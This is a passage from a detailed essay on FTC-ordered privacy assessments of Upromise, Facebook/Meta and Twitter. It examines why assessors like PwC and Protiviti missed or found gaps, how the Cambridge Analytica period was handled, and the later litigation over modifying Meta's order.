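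Gray, who signed the settlement as a lawyer for the FTC, writes that the agency must also approve the assessor. The text only partly supports this. The 2012 order let anyone with one of several standard security credentials serve as assessor without the FTC's approval, and the settlement kept that rule. Upromise could therefore still choose among many professionals, but it could no longer decide with them what to examine.

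An assessor can follow professional standards and still miss what a regulator cares about. The guidance for privacy engagements that Gray quotes lets an accountant cover an entire business or only certain segments of it. In a privacy review of Uber that she also cites, the reviewers wrote that a technical audit of security controls was outside their remit, yet they concluded from policies and interviews that Uber's data security program was reasonably designed.

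Hoofnagle reads the 2014 assessment of TRENDnet, a small company, as illustrating some of the deficits of the whole assessment model. A small company should be easier to assess because it has fewer products to leave out, so his example suggests that Google's size was not the only problem. One report can't show how common such deficits were among small firms, though. Gray also cautions that a small start-up may need only a minimal privacy program. A thin report on such a company could therefore be accurate.

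The FTC had gone further in its 2016 order against Herbalife, a multi-level marketing company. According to Gray, the compliance auditor in that case needs advance approval of his planned work and budget, the FTC can terminate him, and a court can hear disputes that the two sides fail to resolve. This control takes staff time and could strengthen a company's claim to a safe harbor. A company whose assessor followed an approved plan could argue that the FTC had accepted the test in advance and should accept the result. Upromise's settlement has no clause addressing that argument.

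## Facebook, 2012 to 2019: clean reports during the Cambridge Analytica period

Unlike Upromise's assessments, which barely covered the product that mattered, Facebook's covered the riskiest part of its business, the outside developers who build apps on the site. PwC tested Facebook's controls on those developers and gave the company clean opinions in 2013, 2015 and 2017. During those years, one developer collected data on as many as 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. In 2019 PwC reversed its view of Facebook's program.

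### Four reporting periods

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes how, from 2010, anyone who installed a Facebook app gave its developer access to their friends' data as well as their own. Developers could collect friends' birthdays, photos, check-ins and work histories, among dozens of other items. To prevent this, friends had to find a setting on a separate page about apps, where people who used no apps had little reason to look. Very few users changed it. The FTC had called this arrangement deceptive in its first case against Facebook, so PwC did not have to discover the risk itself.

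Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used this access in 2014 through a survey app called "thisisyourdigitallife". According to EPIC, about 270,000 people took the survey, or roughly one for every 320 people affected. Facebook's rules still allowed apps to collect friends' data at the time, as Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) explains, but the rules did not allow Kogan to sell it to Cambridge Analytica.

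| Reporting period | Events | PwC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Facebook removes a warning about apps from its main privacy page (December 2012) | Controls effective, with a caveat about device makers |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Kogan's app collects friends' data (2014); Facebook announces that it will end such access (April 2014) | Controls effective |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | General access ends, but more than two dozen developers privately keep it (April 2015); Facebook executives learn of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica (December 2015) | Controls effective |
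| February 2017 to February 2019 | The transfer becomes a scandal and the FTC announces an investigation (March 2018); the last private access ends (June 2018) | Work incomplete, but PwC would have found the controls not effective |

The warning that Facebook removed in 2012 had told users that people they shared information with could pass it on to apps. Facebook had added the warning around the time it settled with the FTC, and removed it about four months after the order became final. PwC assessed the privacy program under Part IV of the order, which required Facebook to identify foreseeable risks of unauthorized disclosure. The FTC's complaint had already described the risk from this kind of sharing with apps. That requirement applied even if, as PwC could reply, misleading statements to users came under Part I and so fell outside its assessment.

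### The controls on outside developers

In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its privacy program as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. The 2015 and 2017 reports both contain a passage, quoted by EPIC, stating that Facebook has mechanisms to obtain users' consent before it discloses non-public information to developers, and that developers must agree to Facebook's data use policy, terms and platform policies.

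PwC tested the program through interviews and observation, two of the methods it had used at Google. These methods could confirm that developers had to tick a box to get access, but the control would still have passed if Kogan ticked the box and then broke the rules.

Facebook's rules for developers were fairly strict. They prohibited developers from transferring any Facebook data, even in anonymous form, to an advertising network or data broker, and required them to request only the data their apps needed. But the government alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers or their apps. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody checked whether the policy complied with Facebook's rules. Facebook also routinely granted broad access without checking whether an app needed it.

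Kogan's own terms of service openly contradicted those rules. They allowed him to "sell, licence" and archive users' data, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Calls for Stricter FTC Oversight of Facebook and Fines* (2018). In a letter quoted in EPIC's *Senator Blumenthal Calls On FTC To Enforce Consent Order Against Facebook* (2018), the senator told the FTC that "even the most rudimentary oversight" would have uncovered the terms. That is too strong, because Facebook had more than 36 million third-party apps in 2012 and no rudimentary check would cover them all. But PwC could have found the problem without finding Kogan, by picking a few dozen apps and asking Facebook for evidence that someone had compared their terms with its own rules. If the government's account is right, Facebook would have had no such evidence.

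Asking for a record of where the data went would probably have revealed just as much. When Facebook investigated developers' misuse of data in 2018, it could not determine where most of the data had gone after leaving its platform, partly because it had no organized system for tracking the data. Gray had looked for a similar record in PwC's work on Google and found none.

The assessments also contained a claim that Facebook monitored its platform for material misuse by developers. Readers can't judge how well PwC tested this. The 2017 report runs to 54 pages, and the FTC's redactions obscure what PwC studied and how Facebook responded, according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*. No individual signed the report. EPIC points out that its visible text doesn't mention the largest change to the risk in that period, Facebook's decision to cut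 off general access to friends' data in 2015, though the redactions may hide a discussion of it.

The opinion itself is public. In all three reports, PwC certified Facebook's controls in almost exactly the words that the order prescribed.

### The caveat about device makers

The first of those reports did contain a warning. Facebook required phone and device manufacturers to go through a certification process before it gave them special access to profile data, but PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked what the manufacturers told it. PwC wrote that a "lack of comprehensive monitoring" made it harder to detect privacy settings that outside developers had implemented wrongly.

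Facebook responded by changing the control, as MLex learned from the company's 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden. For the next two assessments, the control required manufacturers to agree to Facebook's data use policy rather than validate their compliance. PwC tested the new control and listed no exceptions.

This is the clearest example in the Facebook record of how a finding could disappear from an assessment. PwC reported a real gap in 2013, and the FTC received the report. The gap then dropped out of the results because Facebook had replaced a control with one that was easier to pass. The accountants' rule against incomplete criteria may not have applied, since Facebook had changed one control and not necessarily its overall criteria. But PwC had identified the gap itself two years earlier and could have repeated the warning.

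The damage from this gap is uncertain. The New York Times reported in June 2018 that device makers could retrieve data even from users' friends who believed they had barred such sharing. Facebook replied that the order allowed this because the device makers were its "service providers". The government's 2019 complaint contains no count about them.

### The FTC's questions about acquisitions

FTC staff did read the later reports closely enough to find an omission. In June 2015 they noticed that PwC had excluded "any independently operated affiliates". They wrote to Facebook that the report did not show how the company had handled the effect of acquisitions on its privacy program. They wanted PwC to verify in detail how far the assessment had covered this for each company Facebook had bought.

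Facebook answered on July 14 that the order limited the assessment to Facebook, Inc. It said that companies whose technology became part of Facebook's products had to follow its privacy program, and that those that stayed independent "benefited from a number of controls". PwC addressed a separate two-page letter to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC. PwC confirmed that independent affiliates were outside the assessment, but said it had tested the controls they used when interacting with Facebook's products. It offered to speak with the FTC's staff. The FTC blacked out much of the detail in both letters before releasing them, so an outsider can't tell whether PwC accounted for each acquisition as the staff had asked.

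The exchange had little effect on the next round. In June 2017 the staff again asked about acquired companies, this time apparently to confirm their understanding of what PwC had tested. Facebook replied, "Your letter is correct." PwC sent a letter even shorter than its first, mainly stating that Facebook's description matched the report. Facebook had made one improvement in 2015 by introducing a control specifically for acquisitions, but it did not say whether the FTC's question was the reason.

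EPIC complains that the FTC accepted these answers at face value. EPIC is not neutral, since it brought the original complaint against Facebook and later sued the FTC to obtain the assessments, but the letters support its criticism. The staff had found a real limit on the scope and settled for an explanation of it. Both exchanges concerned acquisitions, and neither required Facebook or PwC to explain the controls on app developers.

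The staff could be more direct when they looked at a product themselves. In April 2016 they reviewed Account Kit, a login tool that Facebook was about to announce. They objected to how Facebook disclosed that it would use authentication data for advertising, and warned that telling people only after they had entered a phone number or email address "likely creates deception". Three years later the government charged Facebook with a similar deception in two-factor authentication, a feature that texts users a code as a second check when they log in. Facebook had been using the phone numbers for advertising without adequately telling users since at least November 2015, so it was already doing this when the staff warned about the same problem in Account Kit.

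Terrell McSweeny, then an FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald in 2018 that it was a struggle to make sure assessments were truly independent. She thought the FTC needed more resources to examine the information behind them.

### Whether PwC knew about Cambridge Analytica

It is not publicly known whether Facebook told PwC about the transfer before PwC completed its 2017 report. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified that executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated the data. Facebook did not inform the affected users at the time, and CBS News found the redacted report unclear on whether Facebook informed PwC. 9to5Mac, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that it was unclear whether Facebook had any duty to do so. The government later accused Facebook of withholding from its assessor how it punished developers who broke its rules,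 but made no such accusation about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC could have learned of the matter without Facebook's help. On December 11, 2015, the Guardian reported that a firm working for Ted Cruz had harvested data on "millions of unwitting Facebook users". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) lists the article among the documents in a later case against Facebook. PwC's report is dated April 12, 2017, sixteen months after the article. The gap in the Safari case was four months.

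PwC has a weaker defense here than it had over Safari, where it could argue that one failure does not mean that a whole program is inadequate. Kogan had obtained the data through access that Facebook gave to apps in general, and only a promise prevented him from selling it. PwC would have needed to ask how many other developers had done the same, and Facebook probably could not have answered.

### The 2019 report

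PwC delivered its fourth report to Facebook on June 6, 2019. The public account of it comes from The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, which draws on documents its reporters obtained a few days after the FTC announced its settlement. PwC said it had been unable to complete its work, but that if it had, it would have concluded that Facebook's controls were not effective enough to give reasonable assurance. PwC therefore did not issue a final adverse opinion. The Hill does not explain what prevented PwC from finishing.

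PwC found that Facebook did not properly authorize the developers who built products on its platform, had no appropriate procedure for handling privacy incidents, mismanaged mandatory privacy training for employees, and did not properly vet new products and features.

The finding on incidents is especially relevant to Cambridge Analytica. PwC wrote that management's control was "not appropriately designed and implemented" to detect, handle and report all incidents, and gave misuse of data by third parties as an example. Assessors often use a company's incident records to decide what to examine. If Facebook already lacked a sound incident procedure in 2015, the transfer to Cambridge Analytica may never have entered the records PwC would have sampled. This could help explain why the 2017 report did not mention the transfer, but it would also mean that PwC had missed a basic weakness in the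 program.

### Why the same assessor changed its view

Facebook had strong evidence of problems with developers' access to user data as early as the second reporting period. This weakens the most charitable explanation for the clean reports, which is that the harm a single developer could do was clear only in hindsight, by 2019. In September 2013 Facebook audited a set of apps and found that they had made hundreds of millions of requests for data over 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 times the number of its monthly users. An employee was surprised "that we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". A month later, senior managers noted that developers were widely misusing their access to friends' data. It is unclear whether PwC ever asked for this material. Hindsight about Cambridge Analytica also does little to explain the new findings on employee training.

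The FTC's investigation probably also influenced the 2019 report. PwC finished the report more than a year after the FTC had announced the investigation, and after privacy groups had attacked the 2017 report. Another clean opinion would have been risky because the FTC could compare it with Facebook's internal documents. However, the 2019 report came about seven weeks before the government's complaint against Facebook, and PwC had given Google a clean opinion almost the same length of time before the Safari complaint. An approaching case was evidently not enough to make PwC report a failure in the Google case, although the Facebook case was much larger and PwC's own work had become part of the controversy.

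Facebook may also have changed its list of controls again, as it did after 2013. Outsiders can't compare the lists without the full 2019 report. But in its comment on incidents, PwC judged design, meaning whether a control would deal with the risk if everyone followed it. PwC could have asked the same question about the box that developers ticked. It would not have needed new criteria, because the 2012 order had always required the assessor to explain how the controls met or exceeded Part IV.

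PwC's best excuse for the earlier reports is that Facebook withheld evidence. The government alleged that how severely and quickly Facebook punished developers for breaking its rules depended partly on how much money they brought in, and that Facebook never told its assessor. Internal documents from 2013 describe a similar approach to data access, in which Facebook would ask apps that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed the data, and would cut off apps that spent less. An assessor who saw only the written rules and some examples of enforcement could easily have missed this. If PwC learned of the practice later, it would have had good reason to distrust the controls on developers. But PwC could have discovered the lack of screening by asking what Facebook did before it let a developer in.

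It's unlikely that Facebook's program had simply become worse. According to the government's complaint, a Facebook vice president told the Wall Street Journal about a "massive cultural shift" toward enforcement that began only after March 2018. If so, Facebook was paying more attention to developers in the second half of the period for which PwC found fault with the program. Most plausibly, PwC looked harder or judged more strictly in 2019, and its earlier opinions were too generous. It's still uncertain how much of PwC's change came from new information and how much from fear of the FTC.

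### The $5 billion penalty

On July 24, 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. Unlike in the Safari case, the government also charged that the company had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program, which contradicted what PwC had certified three times. The government based this charge on the lack of screening and the uneven enforcement since 2012.

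The other counts concerned what Facebook told its users. It had said that they could limit their posts to friends, but it shared those posts with the developers of apps their friends used. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this access, but it let existing apps keep it for another year and privately gave selected developers longer. The counts also covered facial recognition and the phone numbers Facebook collected for two-factor authentication. None charged Facebook with the transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica. The FTC brought separate actions over that transfer against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Kogan. Facebook settled, so no court tried the allegations against it.

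The $5 billion penalty was almost twenty times as large as any earlier privacy or data security penalty worldwide, and equal to about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. At the legal maximum of $42,530 per violation, it corresponds to roughly 118,000 violations. The government avoided Gray's problem of a breach that counts only once by treating each false statement to users as a separate violation, though no judge had to rule on this. The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2, and the two Democrats dissented because they thought it too weak. The settlement also included a new order with stricter terms for assessments.

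In October 2019, FTC chairman Joe Simons wrote to a member of Congress that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors, in the Facebook case and others, by declining to approve them again if their earlier work was "insufficiently rigorous". Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) identified Facebook's removed assessor as PwC. By then the FTC had held PwC's 2015 report for about four years, and the only fault its staff are known to have raised was how the report treated acquisitions.

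### What the shareholder suit revealed

Shareholders began suing Facebook's directors and officers in April 2018, alleging among other things that the directors had ignored warnings that the company was violating the 2012 order. The directors would probably answer that an outside firm had repeatedly found the privacy program effective. In one complaint, published by the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, investors tried to undercut that defense with a section arguing that PwC had improperly certified the program from 2013 to 2017.

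In May 2023, Delaware judge Travis Laster allowed the main claims to proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023), he said the complaint described directors who knew of lawbreaking and "either went along with it or consciously disregarded it". He was ruling on the shareholders' allegations and had not yet heard evidence.

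The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled before it finished. *Facebook Inc. Derivative Litigation*, by Analysis Group, a consultancy that worked for the directors, reports that they settled for $190 million and that the shareholders had sought more than $8 billion. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, also agreed to revise its whistleblower program, code of conduct and insider trading policy. *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, by the shareholders' lawyers at Scott+Scott, calls this the first case to reach trial in which shareholders accused directors of failing to oversee a company's compliance with the law.

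Neither side's account mentions PwC's reports. One of the directors' experts addressed how companies normally share information with their boards, but Analysis Group does not say whether he discussed the assessments. So it is unclear whether the directors read or relied on them. Zuckerberg might have had to address this under oath, but the settlement spared him from testifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

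## Meta since 2020: stricter assessment terms and what they found

Facebook's $5 billion settlement also put the company under a new order, which took effect in April 2020. The order requires the assessor to look for gaps in the privacy program and to show the evidence behind each finding. The first assessor under the new order reported enough gaps that the FTC tried to rewrite it again in 2023. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has been fighting that attempt in court since.

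### Why the FTC changed its terms

Part of the pressure for stricter terms came from the 2018 LabMD ruling, which found an FTC data security order too vague to enforce. *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the FTC then told its staff to review the agency's orders and announced three changes. New orders would spell out specific safeguards, such as encryption and yearly training. Assessors would have to identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep their documents, and the FTC would decide every two years whether to approve an assessor. Boards would have to review the company's security program, and senior officers would have to certify compliance annually.

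An early example is the order against InfoTrax, which ran web portals for multilevel marketing companies. An intruder had exploited weaknesses in its server at least 17 times in two years. Under the order, InfoTrax's assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC by citing trade secrets or attorney-client privilege.

The LabMD decision accounts for the specific safeguards better than for the assessors' new duties, because better record-keeping by an assessor doesn't make a vague order clearer. The FTC had a more obvious reason to add those duties, since PwC had cleared Facebook's program three times during years in which, according to the government, Facebook was violating its order. But the agency was slow to concede a problem publicly. Gray records that after William Kovacic, a former commissioner, called for a review of how the FTC monitored privacy orders, a spokesman replied that "the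 commission believes the privacy audits that undergird FTC consent decrees work".

### Which of Gray's proposals the FTC adopted

Gray's 2018 paper also proposed several reforms. The most far-reaching was for the FTC to hire and direct the assessor itself and make the company pay. She expected the agency to object that the Miscellaneous Receipts Act restricts what it can do with money that Congress has not appropriated. In 2004 the government's accounting office had found that the Small Business Administration broke that law by charging companies for outside assessments. Gray thought the FTC's position was better because a statute required the Small Business Administration to perform those assessments, while no statute requires the FTC to perform any. She did not claim to have reviewed the law fully.

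She also wanted the FTC to publish more of each assessment. Expert readers could then check the assessors' work, which the FTC lacked the staff to do, and assessors who relied too heavily on what management told them would risk their reputations.

| Gray's proposal | Facebook's 2020 order |
|---|---|
| Declare that attestations do not satisfy the assessment requirement | Largely adopted: no finding may rely primarily on management's assertions |
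| Make the board responsible for compliance | Partly adopted: a committee of independent directors oversees the privacy program and the assessor |
| Have the FTC hire and direct the assessor, at the company's expense | Not adopted: Facebook selects the assessor, and the FTC must approve the choice |
| Publish assessments with fewer redactions | Not adopted: there is no clause on publication |
| State that a clean assessment is not a safe harbor | Not adopted: there is no clause on this |
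| Require assessors to consider credible outside complaints | Not adopted: Facebook only has to keep consumer complaints on file |
| Reward companies that report their own violations | Not adopted: Facebook must report certain incidents but earns no stated credit for it |

The two proposals that the FTC adopted, at least in part, created new work for the assessor and the board. Hiring assessors or defending publication in court would have created work for the FTC's own small staff, which may be why it did not adopt those ideas.

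### The assessment clauses

Facebook still chooses its assessor. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), it must submit a name for each assessment to the FTC's Associate Director for Enforcement, who can approve or refuse it. The 2012 order also required that official's approval, but the official had to give detailed written reasons for a refusal, a condition the 2020 order dropped. The FTC has no express power to dismiss an assessor partway through a reporting period, so its practical remedy is to refuse approval for the next period, which may be up to two years away. Facebook can remove an assessor only if a majority of the board's privacy committee agrees.

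There is no clause on fees either. The appeals court opinion in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (Randolph, 2025) describes Facebook as "required to hire" its assessor, which suggests that Facebook still pays. The FTC also did not reserve the right to approve the scope of the work in advance, though it had done so in Upromise's settlement.

The new order limits reliance on management's word more strictly than the old terms did. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Respondent's management", and the assessor must sign a statement that none did. The word "primarily" still allows an assessor to interview employees and give weight to their answers. The criteria changed more. PwC judged Facebook against assertions that Facebook had written, whereas the new assessor must judge how effectively Facebook has carried out each of ten requirements in the order. This makes the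 assessment much closer to an audit. But Facebook still identifies its own risks and designs the safeguards against them, so an assessor who looked only at those safeguards could miss the same risks Facebook missed.

Two further duties reduce that danger. The assessor must identify "any gaps or weaknesses" in the program, including those for which management has listed no control. It must also list the documents it read, the samples it tested and the interviews it conducted, and explain why this evidence is sufficient. It must also keep the underlying documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request, with no exception for privilege or trade secrets. Every assessment now goes to the FTC automatically, whereas Facebook previously kept the later ones until the FTC asked for them.

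Several of the new terms address specific earlier failures. In 2013 PwC noted that Facebook did not properly check on device makers, and the criticism disappeared after Facebook changed the control. Now the assessor and the board committee must go over "material unresolved issues from prior Assessments". If Facebook revises a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version for the time it was in effect and separately explain the basis for its view.

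Facebook must also disclose all material facts to the assessor and may not misrepresent any. This would cover its practice, allegedly hidden from PwC, of treating developers more leniently if they brought in more money. Once Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it has thirty days to tell both the assessor and the FTC. Had that rule been in force in 2015, PwC should have heard about Cambridge Analytica from Facebook. But the duty begins only when Facebook has "verified or otherwise confirmed" the misuse, so a slow investigation can delay the report. Facebook may also withhold privileged material from the assessor, although the assessor can't withhold it from the FTC.

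The board's privacy committee consists entirely of independent directors. It must evaluate the assessor's independence and meet with the assessor at least once a quarter, partly without management present. Shareholders need two-thirds of the voting power to remove a member for privacy decisions made in good faith. These terms give the assessor someone to report to other than the executives whose program it judges.

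Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, must certify every quarter that the program complies with the order "in all material respects" and that he knows of no material failure that Facebook has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. This requirement is weaker than it looks because the order doesn't make him read the assessor's report before he signs. The order lists his personal knowledge, certifications from subordinates, internal summaries of privacy reviews, and incident reports as sources he may rely on, but not the assessor's report. He would have to take account of the assessor's findings if he personally knew of them.

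### Protiviti's first assessment

Facebook proposed Protiviti, a consulting firm, as its assessor, and FTC staff and the Department of Justice approved it. The first reporting period ran from October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021, the first six months of a program that Facebook said it had rebuilt from the ground up. On July 1, Facebook sent the FTC the report, which was more than 230 pages long.

Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, reports that Protiviti said it did not rely on management's assertions and based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. To test Facebook's controls on outside developers, PwC had checked that developers agreed to the rules. Protiviti wrote that its own testing was meant to determine "whether the third-party apps can only operate within the bounds"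 set by Facebook's platform terms, technical documentation and engineers. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, found that the released copy redacted how Protiviti did this testing, how many documents it read and how many people it interviewed.

Protiviti concluded that the program's scope and structure were "logical and appropriately comprehensive" and that the "key foundational elements" of an effective program were in place, although their maturity and completeness varied. But it also wrote that the gaps and weaknesses "demonstrate that substantial additional work is required", and that Facebook should speed up work in one area, apparently automation.

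Most of the individual gaps remain secret. In its cover letter, Facebook (2021) described three general observations and agreed with all of them. Its privacy organization needed to operate as an independent compliance function, the whole company needed to pay more attention to risks, controls and documentation, and the program needed to make more use of technology. According to the FTC's later filing, Protiviti found fault in areas including risk assessment, the review of new products, outside developers, incident management, data retention and deletion, and employee training. PwC's unfinished 2019 report had criticized Facebook in four of these areas: developers, incidents, training and product reviews. Two firms working under different terms found problems in the same areas, which makes it less likely that Protiviti was just being too strict with a new program.

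PwC's and Protiviti's first reports each covered about six months. PwC gave a clean opinion with one caveat, while Protiviti listed so many weaknesses that the FTC later cited their "sheer number". The duty to look for gaps probably contributed to the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because Protiviti was examining a new program after a record penalty, and PwC had turned critical in 2019 under the old terms.

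Facebook publicly presented the result as a success for the process. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), the company's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the order had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, told Swift that Facebook had made its platform easier for users to manage but still collected data about what people said and where they went online. Protiviti's assignment did not cover that complaint. The order requires safeguards for the data Facebook collects but sets no general limit on how much it may collect.

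According to Swift, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, required the FTC to accept Facebook's view of which information was confidential unless the agency could prove that Facebook did not treat it that way. This gave the secrecy a legal basis that Gray could not have known about in 2018. Meta said the FTC made the redactions, with input from Meta and Protiviti. Better assessment terms thus produced a more informative report for the FTC, but not for the public.

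### The 2023 order to show cause

On May 3, 2023, the FTC issued an order to show cause, which notifies a company of proposed changes to an existing order and requires it to respond. Gray had mentioned this procedure five years earlier as one of the more aggressive ways to improve assessments. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* made three main allegations, and only the first came from Protiviti.

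The FTC alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. Protiviti had listed the gaps, but FTC staff made the judgment that together they posed "substantial risks to the public." The FTC singled out the problems with outside developers because the violations that led to the previous case were in the same area. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) pointed out that lawyers reading the public version still could not tell what the assessor had found.

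The second allegation concerned apps that people had stopped using. In April 2018, amid the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook announced that developers would lose access to a user's data if the user had not opened the developer's app for 90 days. In some instances, developers kept receiving this data until June 2020.

The third was about Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Facebook had told parents that children could talk only to contacts whom the parents had approved. From June 2018 to July 2019, however, the Android app failed to check whether everyone in a new group chat had approval to talk to everyone else. Other coding errors let people add unapproved participants to video calls. JD Supra (2023) attributed the finding that Facebook had misled parents to the assessor, but the FTC listed it separately from the assessor's findings, and the errors ended more than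 a year before Protiviti's assessment period began.

Both problems had ended by the time Protiviti's first reporting period began in October 2020, so Protiviti can't be blamed for missing them. But they continued after PwC's last reporting period ended in February 2019, and no public record shows an assessment of the twenty months between the two periods.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of anyone under 18. It also proposed to block the release of any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy program fully complied with the order and had "no material gaps or weaknesses". A law firm's critique, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Meta's services.

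The pause would have given an assessor's findings an immediate consequence, which no earlier order had done. But it would also have made the choice of assessor more important. The FTC's summary of its changes lists no change to the selection process, so Meta would still have picked the firm whose signature it needed to launch a product. A firm that wanted to keep Meta as a client would have had a strong reason to call a gap immaterial.

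### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman called the action a "political stunt". Meta responded formally in April 2024, after several extensions. Meta (2024) argued that gaps were to be expected under the order, which required the assessor to identify them and the board committee to review plans for fixing them. A list of weaknesses from the first six months of a twenty-year order therefore did not prove a violation, Meta argued. It added that Protiviti had never concluded that Meta failed to implement the required program, and that the FTC had identified no harm to users. Meta also said that it had itself disclosed the coding errors to the FTC, and that the agency had known about the ones in Messenger Kids before it issued the 2020 order.

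Part of this is persuasive. If every gap in an assessment counted as a violation, companies would look for assessors who found fewer gaps, which would undermine the most useful clause in the 2020 order. Meta's argument about self-reporting is also a practical example of the problem Gray described, because a company that reports its own mistakes and then has them cited in a complaint has less reason to report the next one.

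Meta's reading of the order is less convincing. It argued that a program satisfies the order if it contains the ten required components. But the sentence it relied on requires Facebook to do those things "at a minimum", words that Meta left out of its summary. The order also calls for a program that "protects" users' information, and it requires the assessor to judge the program's effectiveness as well as its existence. A program could have all ten components and still fail to satisfy the order if enough of them worked badly. Whether Meta's failed depends on how serious the gaps were, which the redactions hide.

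### The dispute over who can change the order

For most of the time since 2023, Meta has disputed whether the FTC has the authority to change the order. To put the 2019 settlement into effect, a federal court entered a five-page order that set the penalty and included the detailed privacy terms as "Attachment A". A few days later, the FTC issued the same terms as its own order. Meta says that the terms belong to the court's order and that only the court can modify them.

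Judge Timothy Kelly rejected this in November 2023, holding that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's version. Two days later Meta sued again on constitutional grounds but failed to get a preliminary injunction. After a hearing in November 2024, the FTC's commissioners concluded in *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that the FTC Act lets them modify consent orders without the company's agreement. They also noted that they could not penalize past conduct in such a proceeding, so even if the FTC won on every point, it would get new terms but could not fine Meta for what Protiviti had found.

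On May 16, 2025, the appeals court sided with Meta on the status of the attachment. Randolph wrote that the two documents were ambiguous, and he relied mainly on what Kelly had written when approving the settlement in 2020. Kelly had described the whole package as the court's order and warned Facebook of harsher penalties if it broke the terms. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC could also modify its own version.

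Meta then renewed its motion to stop the FTC. The government opposed the motion in April 2026, arguing that Meta knew when it settled that the law "allows the Commission to modify its own administrative order", with review by an appeals court afterward (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). At a hearing on the dispute, Meta's lawyer argued that the judge's court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

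By December 2026, more than five years had passed since the FTC received Protiviti's report. The agency took 22 months to act on it, and the litigation has taken the rest. The delay has weakened the FTC's evidence, because its case about the privacy program rests on the program's first six months, and Meta can point to a 2023 assessment and say that the program has since matured.

The report may have had quicker effects inside the company. Facebook told the FTC in 2021 that Protiviti's feedback had led to immediate improvements "in multiple instances", and the board committee had met with the firm four times during the first period. These are plausible benefits of the new terms, but they depended on Facebook's willingness to act, and the public has only Facebook's account of them. No judge has yet considered whether the gaps Protiviti found violated the order.

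## Twitter and X: missed violations and pressure on an assessor

Under a 2011 FTC order, outside firms gave Twitter clean reports covering years when, according to the government, it was misleading users about their phone numbers and email addresses. In 2022 the FTC gave Twitter a new order, structured much like Facebook's 2020 order. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and later renamed it X. The first assessor under the new order resigned without producing a report, and one of the firm's partners testified that the FTC had seemed to want a negative one.

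### The 2011 order and its first assessment

Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Auditors Missed Lapses Later Exposed by Whistleblower* (2022) recounts that the 2011 order followed a 2009 hack that let intruders send phony messages from any user's account. Part I of the order barred Twitter from misrepresenting how well it protected the privacy and security of users' nonpublic information. Part II required a "comprehensive information security program", whereas the orders against Google and Facebook required privacy programs. The order also required the usual outside assessments.

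PwC carried out the first assessment, which covered the 180 days up to September 12, 2011. FTC staff objected that it certified that the program worked but left out the other three things the order required: a list of Twitter's safeguards, an explanation of why they suited the company, and an explanation of how they met the terms of Part II. PwC (2012) answered about two weeks later with a 73-page version.

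PwC seems to have done a good deal of work by then. It reported three rounds of on-site testing and more than 1,000 documents and other items from over 100 employees. The staff's complaint was about the report's explanations, which they could check against the order. Checking whether PwC had tested the right things would have been much harder.

The same document says that PwC was also Twitter's financial auditor, which PwC said did not impair its independence. It also says that Twitter had left four businesses, including TweetDeck and AdGrok, out of the statement on which PwC gave its opinion.

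### Phone numbers, email addresses and advertising

From at least May 2013 until September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, for example through two-factor authentication or password recovery. It also used them to target ads. Advertisers uploaded lists of contact details for people they wanted to reach, and Twitter matched these with its users' details to decide who would see an ad. Twitter did not give users' contact details to the advertisers.

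No assessor reported this publicly. Twitter disclosed it on October 8, 2019. Twitter (2022) described the use as inadvertent and said it had addressed the problem as of September 17, 2019.

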